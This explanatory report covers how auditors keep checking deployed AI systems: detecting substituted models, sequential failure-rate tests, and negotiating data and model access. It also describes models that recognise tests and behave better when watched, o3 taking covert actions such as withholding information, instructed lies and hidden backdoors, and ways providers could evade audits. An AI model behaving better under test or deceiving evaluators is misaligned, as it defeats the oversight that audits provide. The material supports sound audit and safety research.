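In both of ETSI's examples, the company's systems supply the data, and its own engineers run the measurement. Knoblauch and Großmann recognised in 2023 that a company could alter this evidence. They proposed that the auditor inspect the measuring software and calculate a digital fingerprint of its code and settings, a short string that changes if anyone edits them. The software then runs in a sealed package. The auditor's system checks the seal each time the software sends results, and the auditor has to inspect the software again after any change.

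This protects the measuring software but not the data that goes into it. A sealed scanner will correctly report that a folder contains no personal data if the company has already removed the conversations that contained it. Signs of such tampering lie outside the report and can include a log with fewer conversations than the company billed its customers for, or data that goes missing around the time of a release.

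The auditor should therefore choose the sample. Given a list of conversation numbers, the auditor can pick 300 at random and ask for those records, so that the company cannot select flattering ones. But this does not reveal conversations that the company has left off the list. To find those, the auditor can hold 300 conversations through ordinary accounts and check that all of them are listed. If the company had dropped 2% of conversations at random, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one of the auditor's was missing. A company that hides conversations will probably hide the embarrassing ones, so the auditor's 300 should include some that went badly.

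### Models that recognise a test

AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). One danger for auditors is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would with a customer. This weakens the evidence from a passed check much more than the evidence from a failed one, because a model that gives out attack code even when it suspects a test may well do so for a customer.

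A model may identify a conversation as a likely test without changing its behaviour. The auditor can check whether behaviour differs by scoring real conversations in the same way as the tests. If an assistant gives improper help in 1 in 1,000 test conversations but in 5 in 1,000 real ones with similar requests, the audit report should not give the lower figure as the assistant's failure rate. Automated tests are easy to recognise when they consist of thousands of similar requests with no earlier conversation, so auditors can also build tests from real exchanges, with customers' personal details removed.

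Daily checks of the model version, filter thresholds and standing instructions avoid this problem, because they do not depend on the model's answers.

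## Telling a real change in the model from chance variation

A chatbot that gives improper help in 2% of test conversations will average 20 failures per batch of 1,000. Some batches will contain 13 failures and others 27, even if the system has not changed. An auditor who reads new results every day has to separate this chance variation from real change. The auditor has to test both whether the company still serves the model that the auditor examined and whether the audited property, such as the failure rate, has changed.

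### A changed model and a changed result

A model and its test score can each change without the other. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared Llama-3-70B with a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the original scored 78.2% and the copy 77.8%. A company that switched to the copy would be serving a different model, but an exam score certified for the original would still be nearly accurate.

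Conversely, when users share a new jailbreak, the failure rate in real conversations may double while the model and all its settings stay the same. An auditor who measures only the property can't tell these cases apart, which is why Facchini could show that GPT-4.1's bias pattern had shifted but not what OpenAI had done.

### Comparing today's answers with a reference sample

Most ways of detecting a changed model compare its answers with answers from a model the auditor trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both models many times and compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of one). If the two models are identical, an answer from one matches an answer from the other about as often as two answers from the same model match each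 other. The test measures the shortfall:

distance = average match within the reference sample + average match within the new sample − 2 × average match between the samples

To find out how large a distance chance alone can produce, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

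With ten answers per model to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked. It was much weaker when the only difference was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

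The distance is a poor predictor of whether the change matters. Across pairs of endpoints, it explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their scores on a coding test differed.

Anyone can download Llama's weights and produce a reference sample later. With a closed model, the auditor has to collect the sample during the audit, because the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone wants to compare.

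### Partial substitution and honest variation

A provider can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised Llama model into those of the original and found that when 20% of the answers were substituted, model equality testing detected the change no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

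Honest providers can run the same model and still produce different text, because they choose different settings for randomness, penalise repetition or add standing instructions. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to API services with randomness turned off, no service exactly reproduced the output of the same model on the researchers' own machines.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for this variation. It runs its own copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each of the API's answers is under that model. An honest change of settings tends to make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for a shift of that kind. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares that count with the counts from the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

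With 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that diverted 10% of them in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The allowance for honest settings was essential, because without the configurations that penalise repetition, the method flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. The method mainly failed when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's platform with ordinary user settings. In that case, the detection rate never exceeded 7%.

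Under the same conditions, neither model equality testing nor the rank-based test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ever detected 10% substitution. That paper had found the rank-based test more powerful than earlier methods. The results show that a pass on a small sample is weak evidence that no substitution occurred. They do not show that the older tests are useless, because Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves and allowed only 200 requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, also warns against treating a pass as proof that a service provides the advertised model.

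### Cheap tests to run every day

Two methods use only the start of the answer, which makes them cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues' method records the log-probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens. It can detect a single step of further training and would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned these probabilities.

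*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes by comparing a model's answers to selected prompts over time. When randomness is set to its minimum, a model gives the same first token every time to most prompts. On a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing. The researchers find such prompts by trial and error, record 50 answers to each, and later collect three new answers to each of five prompts.

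With only three answers, all three will agree a quarter of the time when two tokens are tied, even if nothing has changed. The method therefore averages over the five prompts, and in a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints the researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight shifts, and Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

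| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | About 250 answers from each model | Diversion of a minority of requests; very small changes in precision |
| API-TAIL | A local copy of the claimed model; 200 answers | Close relatives of the claimed model; any substitution in closed models |
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns probabilities | Changes that appear only later in the answer |
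| Tied prompts | At least one tied prompt, found on 78% of 131 endpoints | Changes on endpoints that hide the first token, as some reasoning models do |

None of these methods identifies the cause of a shift in output, which could be new weights, a new standing instruction or a new graphics card. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) goes further by estimating the share of requests a provider diverts to another model and naming the most likely substitute.

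### What a signed record adds

A provider can show more directly which model it ran by signing a record of the run. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that outside software can't alter. This environment can sign a statement identifying the program and weights it has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit inside one. The hardware signs a statement linking the model's digital fingerprint to the audit code and the result. Later, each answer a user receives comes with evidence from the hardware that the audited model produced it.

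Each valid signature covers the response that carries it, so a provider cannot hide a 5% diversion among signed responses. The slowdown can be modest. When Cai and colleagues tested a small Llama model on one graphics processor, the sealed environment reduced output by about 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. The auditor must trust the hardware maker, and the provider must agree to take part.

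The signature also covers only what is in the record. If the record contains only a fingerprint of the weights, the provider can still relax a filter unnoticed, so *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes signing the sampling settings and filtering rules as well. Commercial signatures do less. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic signs its model's reasoning so that its own API can recognise it later, but the signature doesn't give an outsider independent proof of where an answer came from.

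Auditors should ask for signed records where they can get them and use statistical tests elsewhere. Neither replaces a test of the property.

### The price of testing every week

If an auditor tests the failure rate every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they should expect two or three false alarms in a year when nothing changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

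The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test stricter and therefore larger. For a comparison of two samples, the approximate number of trials in each is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates, z₁ depends on the accepted false-alarm rate, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

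| Change to detect, with 80% power | Error rate per test | Trials in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 5% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 4% | 5% ÷ 52 | 2,500 |
| 2% to 3% | 5% | 3,800 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 5% | 23,500 |

With the stricter error rate, a year of weekly tests needs about 130,000 new trials. The last row applies to an assistant that passes if attackers succeed in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. Human graders could not read that many conversations every week, so for rare failures the auditor has to rely on automatic grading or accept detecting only large increases.

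Reusing one reference sample all year would save trials, but the 52 tests would no longer be independent. If that sample happened to contain unusually few failures, every later week would look worse than it was.

Checking the results more often increases the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every new trial, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

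### A test that allows a look after every trial

Sequential tests avoid this problem. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes one in terms of a gambler who doubts that a system is fair. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each result before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the system were fair. If the system is fair, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often anyone checks the results and however long the betting lasts. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence against the system.

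The same idea works for a failure rate. Suppose the auditor knows the audited assistant fails in 2% of trials and wants to detect a rise to 4%. The score starts at 1. The auditor multiplies it by 2 after each failure, because a failure is twice as likely at 4% as at 2% (0.04 ÷ 0.02), and by about 0.98 after each pass (0.96 ÷ 0.98). The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

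0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 ÷ 0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1

The score then does not grow on average, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. After 380 trials with 8 failures, about the expected number, the score would be 0.12. With 16 failures it would be 36, and the alarm would have sounded.

At a true rate of 4%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.0079 per trial:

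0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.0079

The alarm requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so it takes roughly 380 trials on average. (The score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it, which adds about 30.) At 50 trials a day, that is about eight days. Around 80% of runs would raise the alarm within 600 trials, but about 6% would take more than 1,000.

Most of the drop from 1,140 trials to 380 comes from treating the 2% baseline as known, rather than from the sequential method. A single ordinary one-sided test for a rise above a known baseline would also need about 400 trials for 80% power. The advantage of the sequential test is that the auditor can check the results after every trial and keep going, without having to correct for 52 separate tests.

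Chugg and colleagues' own test compares two groups directly, so it doesn't need a known baseline. Each round multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ × (the difference between the two groups' results), and the gambler sets λ using earlier rounds. On credit, census and health insurance data, ordinary tests repeated without correction raised far too many false alarms. Corrected tests raised fewer, but usually took longer than the betting test to detect unfairness. The betting test can be set to ignore gaps smaller than a chosen tolerance, which suits an auditor who has agreed with the company on how large a change matters.

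Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used a betting test to compare two versions of a model. They removed the safety training from three open models in stages and compared the toxicity of each altered version with the original's. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the least altered versions, and false alarms stayed below 5%. The method needs the old version for comparison, which is another reason to ask the company to keep a snapshot.

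An auditor who tracks many measures can average their scores. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that such an average stays valid even if the measures depend on one another. The auditor would still raise the alarm at an average of 20, but if only one of 20 measures has changed, its own score has to reach nearly 400. That takes about 750 trials, instead of the 380 it would take to reach 20 if the auditor tracked that measure alone.

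### A slow start after a long good run

The simple test reacts slowly if the model behaves well for a long time and then gets worse. After 1,000 trials at a 2% failure rate, the score has typically fallen to about 0.002. If the rate then doubles, the test needs about 1,200 more trials to detect the change, because the score first has to rise back to where it started.

The auditor can restart the test from 1 at every release. With seven releases a year, raising the alarm level from 20 to 140 keeps the chance of a false alarm across all seven tests below 5%. Detecting a rate that doubles on the day of release then takes about 620 trials on average. For changes between releases, which restarting does not address, Zhou and colleagues describe versions of the test that allow for a change at an unknown time. Some tests of this kind limit the average frequency of false alarms rather than the chance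 of ever having one, so the audit contract should state which limit the auditor is promising.

### When the 5% guarantee fails

The calculation assumes that each trial has a 2% chance of failure, regardless of earlier results. Suppose the auditor writes each question in five slightly different ways, and the assistant either fails all five or passes all five. One failed question now multiplies the score by 32, and the chance of a false alarm within the first 25 trials is almost 10%. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) handles such dependence by betting on independent blocks of trials, which here would mean counting the five versions as one trial.

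A badly measured baseline is just as damaging. If an auditor sees 20 failures in 1,000 trials, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%. If it is 2.5%, the chance of an eventual false alarm rises from at most 5% to more than 25%. Above about 2.9%, a false alarm is certain if the test runs long enough. The auditor can run more baseline trials (about 3,000 would narrow the margin to half a percentage point either way), deliberately set the baseline high, or test the old snapshot alongside the current version.

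A change in how people use a model can also change its failure rate. Suppose an assistant fails in 1% of ordinary conversations and 6% of conversations about computer code. If a fifth of conversations are about code, the overall rate is 2%. If more programmers start using it and that share grows to three fifths, the rate rises to 4%, although the assistant is no worse at either task. This shift would not affect results from a test set with a fixed mix of questions. With live conversations, the auditor can weight each kind of request by its share in the original audit, and Chugg and colleagues show how to do this within the betting test. The unweighted rate still matters, because conversations now fail twice as often.

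*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a monitor for credit models that ignores changes in the overall number of defaults and responds only to which borrowers default. It would suit an auditor checking how well a model ranks borrowers, but it would by design miss the doubled failure rate in the chatbot example.

Results from a deliberate search for weaknesses do not belong in the test either, because testers who concentrate on questions that have already caused trouble will find a failure rate above 2% even if the model hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues offer a separate test for such searches, which checks whether the model falls below a required standard on any sizeable group of inputs. This test can sometimes give a result with as few as 20 observations, but it does not estimate how often the model fails overall.

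Real data can break these assumptions badly enough to make the alarm useless. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a study of live forecasting data, one family of sequential detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. Before relying on a sequential test, the auditor should run it for a while on a model snapshot that cannot have changed and count the false alarms.

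### After an alarm

In the forecasting study, the harm came from responding to alarms automatically. An audit alarm should therefore lead to a short investigation before anyone withdraws an approval, unless the failures are dangerous enough to justify a precautionary pause.

The auditor can first save the conversations behind the alarm and have a person read the failures, since a faulty automatic grader can suddenly double the apparent failure rate. The auditor can then run the same questions on the old snapshot. If the snapshot now also fails in 4% of trials, the questions or the grading has probably changed, and the model may not have. If the snapshot still fails in 2%, the auditor can compare the current model's answers with the reference sample, check any signed records and ask the company what it changed.

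The auditor also needs a new estimate of the failure rate. Using the trials that set off the alarm would give too high an estimate, because the test stops just when failures have been unusually frequent. In the extreme case, five failures in a row would raise the alarm and give an estimate of 100%. A fresh sample of 1,500 trials, with its size fixed in advance, would measure a 4% rate to within about one percentage point. Any numerical limit in the contract should apply to this second estimate.

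An alarm about the model's identity should instead lead the auditor to measure the audited property again, since Chauvin and colleagues intend their cheap hourly checks to trigger more thorough tests. If the failure rate is still close to 2%, the auditor can record that the conclusion also holds for the new version and collect a new reference sample for the next comparison.

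## Securing the data and access the auditor needs

After an alarm, the auditor reruns the test questions on an old snapshot, reads the settings history and asks the company what it changed. These steps fail if the company has deleted the snapshot, never logged its filter settings or takes six weeks to answer. The auditor therefore has to secure the data by contract before the audit starts, because much of it is impossible to recover later.

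### Which data answers which question

Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of information that a company might give an auditor, from board minutes to the model's weights. The table lists the kinds that matter most in a continuing audit and the questions an auditor can answer with each. The last column marks the kinds an auditor would not need for a one-time test.

| Audit question | Data required | Needed only because the audit must stay current? |
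|---|---|---|
| Which version gave this answer? | A version record with every response, covering weights, filters, standing instructions and serving software | Yes |
| What is about to change? | Advance notice of changes | Yes |
| Has the model changed, or only the test? | Archived snapshots that the auditor can still run | Yes |
| Were the same safeguards in force all year? | Dated histories of filters and configuration | Yes |
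| How does the system behave with real users? | Random samples of conversations | No, but the auditor needs new samples regularly |
| Do the company's own tests agree with the auditor's? | Internal test results, with methods and failed runs | No, but each new version needs its own |
| What has gone wrong in use? | Incident reports and user complaints | No, but the auditor needs new ones promptly |
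| Who approved a release, and on what evidence? | Decision records, meeting notes and interviews | No |
| Has the company trained or run a model it did not mention? | Accounts of computing use | No |

The four items marked "yes" cost little if the company sets them up in advance. A version record adds a short code to each response. Keeping a snapshot is cheap because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in one terabyte. Running the snapshot costs more because the company has to set aside processors for a model that brings in no revenue.

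A snapshot should include the filters, standing instructions and surrounding software as well as the weights. An auditor with only the archived weights could not have reproduced the version of Claude Code that users complained about in the spring of 2026.

An account of how the company used its computing power is the hardest item to obtain. If the company's processors ran for 10 million hours in a quarter and its listed projects account for only 7 million, the auditor can ask what used the other 3 million. Brundage and colleagues consider such accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take the company's word for it.

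A company that buys its model can give the auditor its own instructions, logs and decision records, but it usually can't archive the model. It can store the auditor's questions with the model's answers, and forward the provider's notices to the auditor on the day they arrive.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Companies resist giving auditors access to the internals of their models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether more queries or more computing power could make up for a lack of this access.

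They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives some information about a model and answers an audit question about it. They varied how much of the model's interior the probe could see, how many queries it could learn from, and how many adjustable numbers (parameters) it had, their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times, varying the data and the probe's random starting point.

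At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind that answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

The first task was to estimate unfairness, measured as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and scored each probe by its average error on held-out models.

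In the second task, the probe had to detect manipulated evidence. A developer who wants to hide an unfair model could answer the auditor's query about one applicant with the model's response to another. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they chose a substitute input that reversed the model's prediction but produced a similarly confident score, so that the fake answer would look plausible.

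The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions.

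The last two tasks use a score called AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen fake or lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating unfairness | Cuts the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
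| Detecting manipulated evidence | Raises AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 conversations adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

More queries can replace access to a model's hidden layers when the auditor can measure the property in question from outputs alone. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate those averages well. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final predictions alone gave an accurate estimate, and access to the hidden layers added little.

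More queries don't help if the outputs lack the information the auditor needs. In the manipulation task, a probe given only yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a false "yes" looks exactly like a true one. Adding the score behind each prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first added 0.05, perhaps because it retained details of the input that later layers had discarded.

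In lie detection, more data partly made up for a lack of access to the model's hidden layers. AUROC averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 reached with only 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. How well data substituted for access also varied between models. Reading only the text of replies gave an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma, and for Mistral's model more data could make up for the missing layers.

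An auditor could use these results to negotiate. If a company refuses to open its model for a bias audit, the auditor can ask for a larger query allowance instead. The auditor should not accept that trade when checking whether the company has tampered with the evidence.

The numbers will not transfer to a real audit. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the lie detectors were trained on lies the researchers had told the models to tell. On other kinds of lies, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. When models changed their usual answer under pressure, the detectors for two models did no better than guessing. Training on more conversations usually made detection of new kinds of lies slightly worse, possibly because the detectors learned quirks of the instructed lies. The charts of resource trade-offs also show the best of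 64 runs as measured on the test data, and an auditor would not know which run was best.

None of the tasks tested an audit over time. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate lie detector for each language model, which suggests that an auditor would have to retrain a detector whenever the weights changed. Retraining would require new labelled examples and access to the hidden layers at every release. One-time access to the model's internals would therefore soon lose its value, whereas the auditor can repeat a test of outputs on any version.

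### Three access levels for the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Unlike the AI Assurance Levels, these describe only what an evaluator can see and do.

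| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and raw written reasoning; versions from during training; a version without refusal training; filters on and off | Standing instructions; topics included in and excluded from training; list and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data; probabilities of each token; responses of the filters | Also tool configurations and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
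| AL3 | Also full access to internal calculations and to the filters themselves | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the evaluation |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their interpretation, which they expect to revise as practice changes. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading developers. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

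Even AL1 would improve on some recent evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The 20-day minimum is harder to fit into a continuing audit. If a version is on sale for eight weeks, or 40 working days, a 20-day evaluation that starts on release day would take up half that time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if the evaluation starts before release, the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days and release something different from what the evaluator tested. One solution is to reserve the full 20 days for the yearly in-depth investigation and use shorter tests at each release.

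If "minor updates" are assigned the lowest level, someone also has to decide which updates are minor. The auditor should have a say in that decision, because even a small edit, such as Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short, can do harm.

Charnock and colleagues argue that model access, information and time do not appear to be substitutes for one another. For example, some backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) would be very hard to detect from outputs, even for evaluators with the full training data. But they accept that one can partly offset a lack of another. Token probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples, which helps an evaluator who is short of time. This broadly agrees with the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, in which substitution worked well for one task, partly for another and not at all for a third.

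### Apollo's case for looking inside the model

Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs of deception before release, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that tests of outputs are becoming less useful because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo and OpenAI measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning in which the model speculated about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

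This experiment required editing the model's reasoning partway through an answer, which an auditor with only black-box access could not have done. Reading the reasoning is not enough either. Anthropic examined the internal calculations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 6.5% of cases, but its reasoning mentioned this in only 0.8%.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, the model's raw reasoning, its activations (the numbers it calculates in its hidden layers while answering), versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and the ability to train the model further. If the developer can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too.

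Apollo also proposes a parity rule. If the company's own evaluators relied on a kind of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This rule suits a continuing audit because the auditor's access grows as the company adopts new methods, without further negotiation. But it gives the auditor nothing extra if the company does little testing of its own.

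Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it carries out such evaluations, and it wrote the proposal with the audit institute that Brundage founded. Still, the o3 experiment is good evidence that outputs alone can understate a problem. There is weaker evidence that activations would let an outside auditor detect deception reliably. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, detectors with access to hidden layers were excellent at recognising the kinds of lies they had trained on, but much less reliable on other kinds. Apollo's proposal would let auditors look for hidden deception, but they would still need realistic examples of it.

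### What companies are afraid of

The main public objection to giving auditors access is that it could expose trade secrets. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because findings could reveal such secrets. *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*, a second-hand Russian-language account of the Reuters story, adds that the companies worry about auditors passing technology to rivals, and are considering having staff watch auditors at work and barring auditors from working for several competing laboratories. Researchers quoted in that account object that what a company calls a trade secret is often also information about a risk.

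The fear has some basis. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how between them. But a ban on working for competitors would shrink an already small pool of experts and prevent auditors from using what they learn at one developer to find the same fault at another.

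Another objection to giving auditors access is security. An evaluator who learns how to get past a filter has knowledge that criminals would want, and a version of the model without refusal training could help with an attack. Every extra account that can reach the weights also gives thieves another target. Charnock and colleagues think a leak by an evaluator is unlikely, but they account for the possibility in their remedies.

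Privacy matters most for usage samples, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages without expecting an auditor to read what they wrote. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets, and that export controls may stop companies from sharing certain information with foreign nationals.

The last objection is that audits take up staff time. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, find files and supervise visits, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and appointing one person to coordinate the audit.

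### Ways to protect secrets, and the scale at which people have tried them

Companies already show sensitive material to outsiders when they merge. The buyer sends a "clean team" whose members can see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. The team works in a "clean room", an isolated office or computer system. An AI company could use the same arrangement for auditors, or give them access to different parts of the system so that none of them sees everything.

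Secure computing can let an auditor analyse data without reading it. For example, to count how many of 50,000 conversations contain attack code, the auditor sends a counting program to a secure enclave (a trusted execution environment), which neither side can look into. The company sends the conversations, and the enclave releases only the total. The enclave can also hide the auditor's test questions from the company, which would stop them from leaking into training data.

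| Method | What it protects | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the company's premises | Files never leave the building | Three researchers at OpenAI for six days, with about 1,300 transcripts |
| Restricted teams | Only named people see the most sensitive material | Common in mergers |
| Controlled API | The weights stay on the company's servers | Further training and token probabilities for some commercial models; filter scores for UK and US government testers |
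| Secure enclave | Each side's data stays hidden from the other | Tests with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, on small systems that customers did not use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company proves a claim mathematically without revealing the data behind it | Probably too inefficient for large-scale use |

Charnock and colleagues add ordinary precautions such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file an auditor opens. These address the risk of leaks without restricting what the auditor can conclude.

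For now, a continuing audit has to rely mainly on controlled APIs for daily checks and on visits for decision records and raw conversations. Enclaves would protect both sides better, but nobody has shown that they work for a full-sized model in daily use. Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient for a test that should run every night.

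Auditors could also work inside the company permanently. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, and that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for this.

### The terms of an outside investigation at OpenAI

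In practice, auditors' access depends heavily on what the company offers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate how its AI agents behaved in a security incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their access.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. Their scope was limited to seven agreed questions about a fixed period, which excluded other matters such as OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. They could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems, but they could request it, and OpenAI supplied additional data several times. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

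The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators able to study only what the model had already done. They could not repeat a situation with one detail changed to see whether the model would behave differently. A promise to archive a snapshot is therefore of little use to an auditor unless it includes the right to run the model, in an isolated environment if necessary.

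The first plan allowed only two days on site. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the incident. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided another 1,196 from a broader search, including some duplicates. METR significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. If the investigators had published after the first visit, they would have based their conclusions on a smaller, less representative set. An auditor therefore needs the right to request more data after writing a draft.

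The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them. A company can avoid this problem by logging the time and version of each action from the start.

The investigators also needed a lot of computing power. They used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, mostly because the transcripts were too long for three people to read, and OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold between the first and last visits. Goyal and colleagues found that larger probes added little to lie detection, but they measured the size of a small detector, so their result does not show that auditors can search millions of words with little computing power.

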